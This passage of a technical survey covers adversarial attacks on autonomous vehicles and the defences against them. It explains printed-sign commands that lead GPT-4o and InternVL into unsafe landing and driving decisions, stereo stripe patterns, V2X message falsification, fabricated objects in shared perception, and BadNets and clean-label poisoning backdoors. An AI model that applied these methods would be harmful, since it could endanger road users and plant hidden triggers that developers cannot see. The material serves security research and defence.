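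The attacker cannot see inside the model but can query it, and knows the task and the operator's standing instructions. The attacker uses a second language model to generate short phrases, tests them on a set of pictures, and feeds the results back to get better ones, ending with a list of up to ten. A search procedure then tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps those that work on the most pictures, and samples more like them.

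A sign designed for many pictures is reusable, as is a sticker designed that way. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing picture, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 84% of the time, but the rate fell to 48% when they placed the signs in new scenes. A single sign designed for the whole set succeeded on 73% of the pictures in the set and 71% of new ones.

The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, in per cent.

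| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, pictures used in design | Sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 29.4 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 14.5 | 92.5 | 66.5 |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was in view, so the attack's success rates on that model overstate its effect. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 95.5% for aerial tracking, the highest reached, and MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un'auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* gives 68.1% for drone landing.

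For all the results in the table, the researchers inserted the sign into the pictures digitally. The DriveLM pictures come from a public collection of recorded drives, and the others come from simulators. Burbano and colleagues also simulated complete drone flights. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it headed for a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a "Safe to land" sign.

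For the physical trial, the researchers printed the signs and used a small robot car with a second robot car blocking its path. They took photographs with the robot's camera, varying the light and the positions of the obstacle and sign, and recorded each model's command. Without a sign, GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded from the sign that it was "safe to move forward".

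To separate the effects of wording and colour, Burbano and colleagues optimised each without the other. For the unoptimised wording, they used a phrase from an earlier attack method or a random one from their own list. The DriveLM figures cover only attempts to make the car proceed.

| Task | Model | Weaker wording, optimised colours | Listed phrases, plain colours | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
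| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 6.3 | 25.5 | 72.8 |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 26.0 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 58.3 | 66.2 | 84.2 |
| DriveLM | InternVL | 43.1 | 50.6 | 55.2 |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 40.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 |

Wording mattered more than colour in every row, but changing the colour nearly tripled the success rate for drone landing with GPT-4o. MotorBox reports that yellow letters on green worked particularly well in several tests, and that the researchers cannot fully explain why such small changes matter. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix also worked in the scenes shown in the paper, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders read.

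Burbano and colleagues suggest defences but do not test any. A filter could remove text from the picture, but a car sometimes has to follow a temporary sign held by a road worker. Authentication works only when the people allowed to give orders are identified in advance, which is impossible on a public street. They conclude that the system has to assess whether an instruction fits the situation. In the robot trial, GPT-4o had the information it needed to do this and still gave the wrong command. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

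### Repeating patterns and false depth

A second camera could help expose false LiDAR points, but patterns in the scene can mislead a pair of cameras too. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and an object that shifts by d pixels between the two pictures is at a depth of

Z = fB / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the lenses. Suppose fB is 120 pixel-metres. An object that shifts by 10 pixels is then 12 metres away. To find the shift, the software takes a small piece of the left picture, slides it along the same row of the right picture and picks the position where the two look most alike.

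If the surface has stripes that repeat every P pixels, the piece fits equally well at shifts of d, d + P, d − P and so on. With d = 10 and P = 5, the candidates include 5, 10 and 15 pixels, which correspond to depths of 24, 12 and 8 metres. Both pictures are genuine and match perfectly at each of these depths, so repetition is another source of depth errors that an agreement check cannot detect.

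Small imperfections then determine which depth the software picks. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. Sampling can favour a false match. In a simplified example, the true shift is 10.4 pixels, the stripes repeat every 4.6 pixels, and the software tries only whole-pixel shifts. A shift of 10 pixels fits imperfectly, but 15 fits exactly, because 10.4 + 4.6 = 15. The software then places the surface at 8 metres instead of 11.5. By changing the stripe spacing, an attacker can influence which false match the software picks.

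Bhupathiraju and colleagues made the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, perceive obstacles as up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. They also tested Intel's RealSense D435 camera, two widely used matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the same basic vulnerability across the sensors, algorithms and models.

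In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made the perception system of the vehicle behind underestimate the distance to part of the car. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and the attack was feasible in simulations at up to 40 kilometres per hour. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says the same errors can happen without an attacker, for example when a camera faces a fence with regular bars. Designers therefore have a reason to fix the weakness even if they consider an attack unlikely.

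Xing, Cao and colleagues report in *DepthVanish* that repeating an optimised texture works well on digital pictures but poorly on a physical patch, so they also optimised the intervals in the pattern. The resulting patches misled several stereo networks and a RealSense camera, though the depth errors were smaller in the physical tests than in the digital ones. The stripes in *Illusion of Depth* exploit the matching process directly, without machine learning, which may explain why they worked on real cameras. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also reports that repetition was one of the three pattern features that most disturbed stereo networks.

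An attacker can also cause false matches with light alone. In *DoubleStar* (2021), two beams create glare in both lenses, and the software matches the glare from one beam with the glare from the other. Projectors 9 metres away produced a false obstacle close to the camera. In a different arrangement, the false depth merged into the background and concealed a real obstacle.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found state-of-the-art defences ineffective against their stripes. Their own defence uses the similarity scores that the software computes for each candidate shift. On a striped surface, several shifts have nearly the same score, which suggests that the depth is ambiguous, so the software can suppress the suspect value. For neural networks, the researchers changed the models to respond differently to repeated patterns. An adaptive attacker might try to disturb the pattern just enough that the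 false match scores clearly higher than the others.

If the defence leaves part of the picture without a depth value, the false input becomes missing information, which the system can detect. In 2018, Yoshida, Nohira and colleagues likewise separated attacks that prevent stereo cameras from measuring depth from attacks that create an illusion.

### Checking an object's motion against its class

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a detector that checks the perception system's output. For each object, the perception system outputs a class and a track, which is a series of boxes around the object in successive frames. PercepGuard passes the track to a separate neural network, trained on the tracks of different kinds of object, which predicts a class without using the image. If the two classes differ, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example,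 an attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind classifies the car as a pedestrian. The car's box would still be wide, stay in the middle of the road and move like a car.

On recorded drives, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of patch attacks and raised false alarms on at most 5% of genuine objects. Detection fell to 85.6% when Man and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, in which the patch also had to change the bounding boxes, for instance by making them tall and narrow. They then gave the network its own vehicle's speed and the object's relative speed, which raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99% in simulation.

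Checking an object's speed helps because an attacker then needs more than a tall, narrow box to imitate a pedestrian. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second detects a "pedestrian" 20 metres ahead, a person standing there would be 12.5 metres away half a second later and would look 60% taller. If the box stays the same size, the object must be moving at about 54 kilometres per hour, so it can't be a pedestrian. To evade the check, the attacker must also make the box grow at the right rate, using a patch of limited size on an object whose distance hardly changes.

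In real-world trials with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, some of them adaptive. This is one of the better results for a detector against attackers who know about it, though the sample is small. False alarms are a practical problem, because a car in a city passes hundreds of road users and, at a false alarm rate of 5%, could not brake for every alarm. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, gives PercepGuard an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 reconstructed attack sequences, compared with 0.812 to 0.834 for the rival. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one measure, and a perfect score is 1.

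PercepGuard detects only changes of class, and it cannot tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign because both stand still. It also misses hidden objects, which have no track to check, and commands printed on a sign, because the sign is still correctly classified as a sign. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts the bounding boxes slightly without changing the class, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 such scenes. For traffic signs, Man and colleagues point to earlier work that checks whether shape, colour and text fit together, since a real stop sign must be an octagon.

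*AD$^2$* (2026) proposes a different consistency check, using a detector trained on pictures from overlapping cameras and successive moments. This suits attacks that alter one camera's picture. A printed sign should pass this check more easily, because it looks the same to every camera that sees it and stays in place from frame to frame.

### What denoising and corruption training can do

Image denoising assumes that errors are small and vary independently from pixel to pixel. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours reduces independent noise to a third, but it only blurs the edges of a sticker 30 pixels wide. A filter strong enough to erase the sticker would also erase the lettering on the sign. Denoising a picture of stripes only makes the stripes clearer. More generally, Man and colleagues argue that defences designed for small perturbations don't apply here, because a physical change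 small enough to satisfy those defences' assumptions would be almost impossible to produce.

Denoising could still weaken an attack that depends on fine detail, particularly at a distance, where a sign covers few pixels. Corruption training makes a model more reliable in bad weather and poor light, which removes some ordinary errors that an attacker could exploit. But it doesn't train the model to ignore a clear, well-lit object designed to mislead it. It may help an attacker who uses printed commands, because a model that reads real signs well in rain will probably read false ones well too. Burbano and colleagues attribute their attack's higher success rates against GPT-4o on new pictures to the model's better text recognition.

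*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tests both methods against a scratched transparent cover that an attacker places over the lens to shift the depth a model estimates from the picture. The cover alters the optics rather than the scene, but both methods might be expected to stop the attack because its effects resemble ordinary dirt and glare. None of the image-enhancement methods tested neutralised it, and two of them left about 30% to 45% of the depth shift in daylight. Training on scratched pictures did not stop an attack optimised again for the retrained model. When a scratched cover was placed over one lens of a RealSense stereo camera and the other lens was left clean, the camera still reported a dense false surface much closer than the real one.

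### Tests on commercial cars

Most of these attacks target research models, and a car on sale may respond differently. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed the patterns using publicly available AI models and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, car and AI model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

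Poor reproduction of the attacks probably does not explain their low success rate on commercial cars. Wang and colleagues first repeated three attacks on the research models from the original papers. The 2018 sticker attack succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper, and the other two matched or exceeded their published rates. Some attacks also worked on commercial cars. The overall success rate there was exactly two in thirty, so the two combinations that worked must have done so every time. For one of them, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% on unfamiliar models.

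Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature they call spatial memorisation is part of the explanation. Once a commercial system has detected a sign, it stores the sign and its location until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection the whole time the sign is detectable, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one detection.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the system has n chances to detect the sign, and the attack works each time with probability p, independently of the other times. Then

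P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ, and P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten chances the results are:

| Success at each moment | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | almost 0% | 89% |

In practice, a sticker that works at one distance will usually work half a metre closer, so successive frames are not independent and the real gap may be smaller. Wang and colleagues used their own, more detailed measures and found that, after accounting for memorisation, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had white-box knowledge.

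Systems presumably memorise signs so that a passing lorry or a moment of glare does not erase them from the display. If so, a defence against missing data also offers some protection against attacks that hide signs. But memorisation helps an attacker who wants to display a false sign, because a phantom shown for a fraction of a second can stay in the system's memory until the car has passed.

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, and an attacker who could buy the same car and experiment on it might do better than one who designs stickers using a research model. Still, neither of the newer attacks has comparable evidence from production cars. MotorBox notes that Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models, which differ from the more specialised vision systems in cars on sale. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used commercial cameras and a real vehicle, but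 the braking test involved a driving framework rather than a manufacturer's own system.

A more basic objection, from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues' *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), is that papers on adversarial examples rarely describe a realistic attacker who would have to limit themselves to tiny changes. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and a self-driving car needs to cope with missing signs anyway. Man and colleagues agree that limiting how visible the attacker's changes are makes little sense for a car, because nobody inspects its camera pictures. They instead limit the patch's size, position and strength.

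The objection is strongest against stickers that hide a sign, since vandalism has the same effect and is easier. It is weaker against a printed command, because covering or removing a sign would not make a car drive towards pedestrians it has already detected. A projected pattern can make a car brake hard for half a second and, unlike an obstacle thrown onto the road, leave nothing for an investigator to find.

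## False messages between connected vehicles

Connected cars supplement their own sensors with messages from other vehicles, an exchange called V2X ("vehicle to everything"). About ten times a second, each car broadcasts its position, speed, acceleration and heading. Receivers use these messages to warn of collisions, for instance with a car that is still out of sight round a corner. An attacker who takes part in the exchange can send false numbers without needing a laser or printed sign.

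Receivers can test a message in three layers: a digital signature, fixed rules about range and motion, and a trained detector. Engineers usually use "plausibility check" to mean only the rules.

### What a signature proves

Each car has a secret key and a certificate from a trusted authority. The car computes a signature from the message and the key. A receiver uses the certificate to verify that a certified device sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. This stops a stranger who has a radio but no certified key from sending messages that pass the check. The certificate also limits which services the sender may use, so the authority can prevent an ordinary car from posing as a traffic light, for example.

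A valid signature doesn't show that a message's contents are true. *SECREDAS* (2023) describes how the unit that sends a car's messages can validly sign falsified values without detecting the attack. The attacker doesn't need a stolen key, only a way to alter the speed or position inside the car before the unit signs it. True values can also mislead if they arrive late. At 30 metres per second, a position that is one second old is wrong by 30 metres. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) includes this kind of delay attack in its tests.

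Signatures are more useful after someone has recognised a false message. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a scheme in which cars report suspicious messages and their certificates to a central authority, which investigates and can revoke the sender's credentials. However, cars change certificates regularly to protect their drivers' privacy, which makes it harder for nearby cars to build a record of any one sender.

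### A false message that obeys the rules

Park, Park and Jeon (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Plausibility Checks in V2X Security*, a paper from the MobiSec conference, use four rules. Speed must not exceed 40 m/s, acceleration 7 m/s², or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, 15 m/s³. The fourth rule compares three reported values:

|a_lat − v · r| ≤ 5 m/s²,

where a_lat is the sideways acceleration, v the speed and r the yaw rate, which measures how fast the car is turning. A car that turns at 0.2 radians per second while travelling at 20 m/s should report a sideways acceleration of about 4 m/s².

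A receiver can compare position with speed in the same way. Suppose a car travels at a steady 20 m/s and moves 2 metres between messages. The receiver allows the reported movement to differ by up to 0.5 metres from what the reported speed implies. An attacker wants the car to seem 10 metres further ahead than it is, so that the car behind follows too closely.

| Message | Reported movement | Reported speed | Movement implied by speed | Difference | Result |
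|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 2.0 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 m | 0 m | accept |
| sudden jump | 12.0 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 m | 10.0 m | reject |
| small steps | 2.2 m | 20 m/s | 2.0 m | 0.2 m | accept |
| small steps, speed altered too | 2.2 m | 22 m/s | 2.2 m | 0 m | accept |

The small steps add up to 10 metres after five seconds. A tighter tolerance would catch them but cause more false alarms, and it would not catch the last version, in which position and speed agree perfectly. In that version, the attacker avoids breaking the other rules by raising the reported speed by 0.1 m/s per message for two seconds. This looks like a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s², and four seconds after that the reported position is 10 metres too far ahead. As in the blind direction of the residual test, the false numbers describe something that could really have happened.

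Rules can also reject many honest messages. In the simulated data that Park and colleagues used, only 21% of honest messages passed, about the same as the share of false ones, so the rules didn't separate the two. Park and colleagues still call the rules an effective first filter for stopping almost 80% of the false messages. Almost all failures of the range rules came from the jerk limit, which Park and colleagues attribute to how the simulator handles acceleration, so honest messages from real cars might pass more often.

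### Learned misbehaviour detection

The third layer is a model trained to recognise false messages that have valid signatures. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published *VeReMi*, a set of simulated message logs, so that such detectors could be compared, and larger versions followed in 2020 and 2026. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), for example, uses VeReMi data. It gives the model six fields from each message (time, temporary identity, position, speed, acceleration and heading) and labels a message false if its values differ from the simulator's record of what the car did. The data cover 19 types of attack, and 30% of the vehicles misbehave.

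Many of these attacks are crude, such as broadcasting random positions or repeating a single one. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version with more realistic traffic and 15 attack types that are harder to detect. This version labels a message false only if at least one value deviates by more than a set amount, so a detector trained on these labels learns to treat smaller falsifications as honest.

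Park and colleagues tested small falsifications of this kind on an earlier version of VeReMi. Their attacker is an insider with a valid certificate, so they assume every message passes the signature check. The attack starts only when the time to collision, the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, falls below three seconds. The attacker then changes the reported speed by about 0.08 m/s on average, spreads the change over four messages, and adjusts acceleration and yaw rate to match.

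Of 3,250 altered messages, 3,242 (99.8%) passed the rules. This rate is less impressive than it looks, because the attack program runs the rules itself and keeps only changes that pass. The effect on the detectors is more informative:

| Detector | False messages caught before | False messages caught after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a network that reads ten messages in sequence | 98.7% | 42.2% |
| random forest | 76% | 73% |
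| simple neural network | 7% | 2% |

Only the first row is useful for judging the attack, because the other two detectors could barely distinguish false messages from true ones even before it. The LSTM result is striking because the attack doesn't use the detector's gradient or outputs, so an adaptive attack might do even better. However, Park and colleagues didn't test whether retraining the LSTM on altered messages would restore its performance.

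The study's safety claim is harder to accept. It reports that the average time to collision rose from 2.79 to 9.80 seconds, hiding every dangerous situation. A speed change of 0.08 m/s could have this effect only if the cars were about 30 centimetres apart and closing at 0.11 m/s. At a more typical gap of 14 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the same change adds less than a twentieth of a second. The increase probably comes from how the study computed the times. The whole experiment was also simulated.

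A receiver can also check whether messages agree with its own sensors. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) uses this comparison as its first layer of detection. Like other agreement checks, it fails if the attacker manipulates the sensors too. It also can't test messages about cars that the sensors can't detect, which are the most useful messages.

### Fabricated objects in shared perception

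In shared perception, cars exchange what their sensors detect as well as their own positions, so one car can detect a pedestrian behind a lorry using another car's LiDAR. Some systems send raw point clouds, while others send only the boxes around detected objects. Most research focuses on an intermediate approach, in which each car sends a feature map, a grid of numbers from the inner layers of its neural network. The receiving car's model combines these maps and detects objects in the combined map.

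Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested how well a single participant could add or remove objects in a neighbouring car's view (*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, 2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024). Their attacker controls one car and its software, and so can edit LiDAR points directly instead of hitting a moving sensor with a laser. This avoids the main difficulties of LiDAR spoofing.

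To add a car to a shared point cloud, the attacker places a computer model of a car at the chosen spot and calculates where their own LiDAR's beams would have hit it, so the false points match the geometry of a real scan. Removing a car is harder, because other vehicles nearby still send points from it. Deleting the attacker's own points worked only 5% of the time. The attacker therefore surrounds the real car with points from an optimised shape, so that the detector no longer recognises the combined points as a car.

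When vehicles share feature maps, the attacker runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on a copy of the model, which every participant has installed. The attacker has time for only one step per scan and must take it before the other cars' current data arrive. The attack therefore starts from a rough fake made in advance and carries its perturbation from one scan to the next, moving it with the target.

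Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran each attack on 300 simulated scenes with three to five connected cars. The last column shows how often their own defence detected the attack.

| Shared data | Goal | Attack succeeded | Defence detected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| point clouds | add a car | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| point clouds | remove a car | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| feature maps | add a car | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| feature maps | remove a car | 99.3% | 83.6% |
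| boxes | add a car | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| boxes | remove a car | 0.3% | not tested |

An attempt to add a fake car counted as a success if the detected box overlapped the chosen spot at all, which is a lenient standard. Attempts to remove a real object fail when cars share finished detection boxes, because a box from one honest neighbour is enough to keep the object in view. In data recorded with three real cars on a test site, a fake vehicle made the Apollo driving software stop during a right turn. In another scene, Apollo failed to yield to a vehicle that the attack had erased, and reported a collision.

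### Comparing free and occupied space

Older LiDAR defences work poorly here. CARLO rejects objects that too many beams seem to pass through. When the attacker calculates beams that all stop at the fake car's surface, CARLO does little better than chance, and more than 70% of these attacks still succeed.

The defence that Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed uses the other cars as witnesses. Each car divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas and broadcasts this map. An area is free if the car's laser beams reached the ground there, and unknown if something blocked the view. If Oᵢ is the area that car i reports as occupied and Fⱼ the area that car j reports as free, their conflict is the overlap

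Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ.

An adaptive attacker can avoid this conflict by sending a map that leaves out the falsification along with the false sensor data. The receiver therefore also compares the merged maps with its model's final detections. A car detected in space the maps mark as free is probably fake, and an occupied area with no detected object suggests that the attacker removed one. Falsifying the map as well doesn't avoid this test, because the attack only works if it changes the final detections, and an honest car's map contradicts the change.

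The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, higher than the 81% to 84% in the detailed results. Missing objects are harder to find than invented ones. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues counted ordinary perception errors as well as attacks, the defence found only 38% to 43% of missing objects, mainly because many were beyond the range of the maps.

The method requires at least one honest car with a view of the area being checked. In the study's data, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower on a quiet road with only two connected cars. Comparing the maps reveals a contradiction but doesn't always show which car is lying, and a majority vote helps only if most of the cars are honest.

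### Small shifts and misplaced trust

The map comparison has to ignore small conflicts, because two uncompromised cars never measure a scene at exactly the same moment or locate themselves perfectly. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) exploits this tolerance by shifting a real car by up to half a metre instead of inventing one. The defence flags conflicts above about 2.7 square metres. Inventing a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide creates a conflict of 7.2 square metres, while moving a real car of that size half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only 2.

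At shifts this small, the comparison caught 4.6% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. The errors grow in later stages of the driving software. If a car in the next lane seems to edge sideways over several scans, the prediction software may forecast that the car will cut in. In simulated drives, this caused unnecessary braking in 9 of 12 scenarios. The reverse attack, which makes an approaching car seem to stay away, raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10.

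Defences that score a sender's whole feature map also miss the shift. LUCIA, a defence from the 2025 paper *From Threat to Trust*, lowers the weight of senders whose maps differ from the other senders' maps. The attack changes less than 0.04% of the map, so the attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose comparing only the part of each map around an object that could affect the car's path. This comparison detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated driving scenarios and about half of those in real recordings, with 5% false alarms.

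The full attack amplifies the false features so that they outweigh those from honest cars. Much of the defence's success comes from detecting this amplification, which an attacker could leave out. In single scans from the real recordings, the full attack moved the target as intended 76% of the time, and the defence caught 80.5% of attempts. Without amplification, the attack still worked 58% of the time, and the defence caught only 9% of attempts. An attacker who knows about the defence would probably accept the lower success rate.

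A sender's record of past behaviour can also dilute a lie. A sender who reports a hundred objects correctly and lies about one has been right 99% of the time. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) therefore assesses each suspicious pair of sender and object separately, and gives contradictions more weight when other cars provide strong evidence. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) adds checks over time, because false messages can fit the scene in a single scan but change unnaturally from one scan to the next.

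All these defences assume that a car that disagrees with the others is probably at fault. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this assumption without any false message. The attack uses a physical object that LiDAR detects from some directions but not others. One design has parallel panels, so beams from one side pass between them while beams from another side hit a surface. A car that fails to detect the object accurately reports what its LiDAR measured, but its report contradicts those of its neighbours, so it loses their trust.

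When Liu, Wang and colleagues targeted an honest car, the defences flagged or suppressed it in up to 88% of scenarios. A more sensitive defence catches small falsehoods better but is also easier to turn against honest cars. As a remedy, each car can mark the areas where its perception is uncertain, and the others leave those areas out when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and data. However, an attacker might mark the area around a fabricated object as uncertain, so the remedy could weaken protection against ordinary false messages.

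### Flooding and jamming the channel

An attacker can also delay or block genuine messages by flooding the channel with other messages or jamming it with noise. A rate limit counters flooding by discarding messages from any sender who exceeds a set number per second. Channel switching counters jamming by moving messages to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover.

Neither defence affects the false car in the worked example. It sends ten messages a second, like every honest car, so a rate limit has nothing to discard. When the cars switch channels, the attacker switches with them as a legitimate participant. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (2022) similarly distinguishes detectors that use statistics about a sender's messages from detectors that examine the content. Statistics can reveal a flood of messages, but only detectors that examine content might catch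 a well-formed false message.

The two problems overlap when one attacker pretends to be many cars, for example to simulate a traffic jam. VeReMi NextGen includes this attack. The attacker sends far more messages than one car should, but a per-certificate message limit won't detect this if each invented car has its own certificate.

Delivering messages more reliably also helps the attacker. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues dropped 10% of all shared data at random, their attacks succeeded 10% to 20% less often, partly because some of the false data never arrived. An anti-jamming defence that restores lost messages also restores the false ones. But it protects the check that compares free and occupied space, which needs a map from an honest car. An attacker who could jam that car's broadcasts without blocking their own would remove the evidence against the false object.

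## Poisoned training data that passes inspection

Data poisoning happens while a developer is still collecting training pictures, whereas a false message between cars has to deceive a system that is already on the road. The poison has to pass the developer's plausibility checks, in which a person compares pictures with their labels, software removes outliers, and a test on fresh pictures measures the finished model's accuracy. If it passes, the system can later misread an unaltered photograph, so checks on its live input find nothing wrong.

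### Random label errors

A careless wrong label in training data is the counterpart of sensor noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled pictures to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified more than 90% of MNIST digits correctly. With 10 random labels for every correct one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 85%. With 5, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for more than 70% of ImageNet pictures.

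The label counts explain the MNIST result. With ten classes, 100 random labels include about ten of each class, so for every clean label the training set contains about 11 correct labels and 10 of each wrong one. The correct label is the most common, and the wrong ones largely cancel out because they pull the network in different directions. The networks also tolerated uneven errors, as long as the correct label stayed slightly ahead. An attacker who could put the same wrong label on two copies of each clean picture would outnumber the correct label with a fiftieth as many added labels.

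The network needs more clean labels as the proportion of random ones grows. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Errors that replace correct labels also do more harm than errors added alongside them. Rolnick and colleagues state that they assume the errors come from a random process, not an adversary.

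The attacks below aim to cause a few chosen errors and leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged, because a developer testing the model would probably notice a drop in overall accuracy.

### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small sticker, appears in the picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, created backdoors in three steps:

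1. Choose a trigger.
2. Copy some training pictures, add the trigger to each copy and change its label to the class the attacker wants.
3. Train the network on the original and altered pictures together.

The network can fit both the ordinary and the poisoned pictures, because the trigger never appears in the ordinary ones. In the traffic sign networks, some groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present.

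On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The network gave the false digit for at least 99.9% of triggered pictures, while its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when altered pictures made up only 10% of the training set.

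The researchers then attacked a detector for US stop signs, speed limits and warning signs, using a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger. On signs without the square, the detector was 89.3% accurate, compared with 90.0% for one trained on clean data. It classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. A real sticky note on a stop sign near the researchers' office had the same effect. Unlike stickers that fool a network trained on clean data, this trigger needed no optimisation, because the network had been trained to respond to it.

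Part of the backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they started from a network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

This method's weak point is its labels. Anyone who looked through the altered pictures would find stop signs labelled "speed limit". That does not matter in *BadNets*, where the attacker trains the network on the user's behalf and the user tests only the finished network. A developer who trains the model in-house and checks the labels has a much better chance of noticing the attack.

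### Clean-label feature collision

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned picture has the label an honest person would give it. The best-known early method comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose the attacker wants the system to classify one particular photograph of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for the picture x that minimises

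‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The first term brings the picture's features closer to the fish's, the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between them. The search starts from b. Each round takes a gradient step towards the fish's features, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards the dog's.

A person sees a dog in the poisoned picture and labels it "dog", but the network extracts features from it like those of a fish. Training then shifts the network's decision boundary to put the picture on the dog side. The genuine photograph of the fish lies close to the poisoned picture in feature space, so it ends up on the dog side too.

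Developers often take a network trained on a large dataset and retrain only its last layer for their own task. Shafahi and colleagues attacked this setup by adding one poisoned picture to 1,800 clean training photographs of dogs and fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and every attack succeeded. Average accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The task favoured the attacker, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could always fit the poisoned one.

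A single poisoned picture failed when the researchers retrained all the layers. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison again had the features of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The researchers then made 50 poisons from different base pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, the network then classified a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. This network was small and already trained, and its accuracy without poison was only 74.5%.

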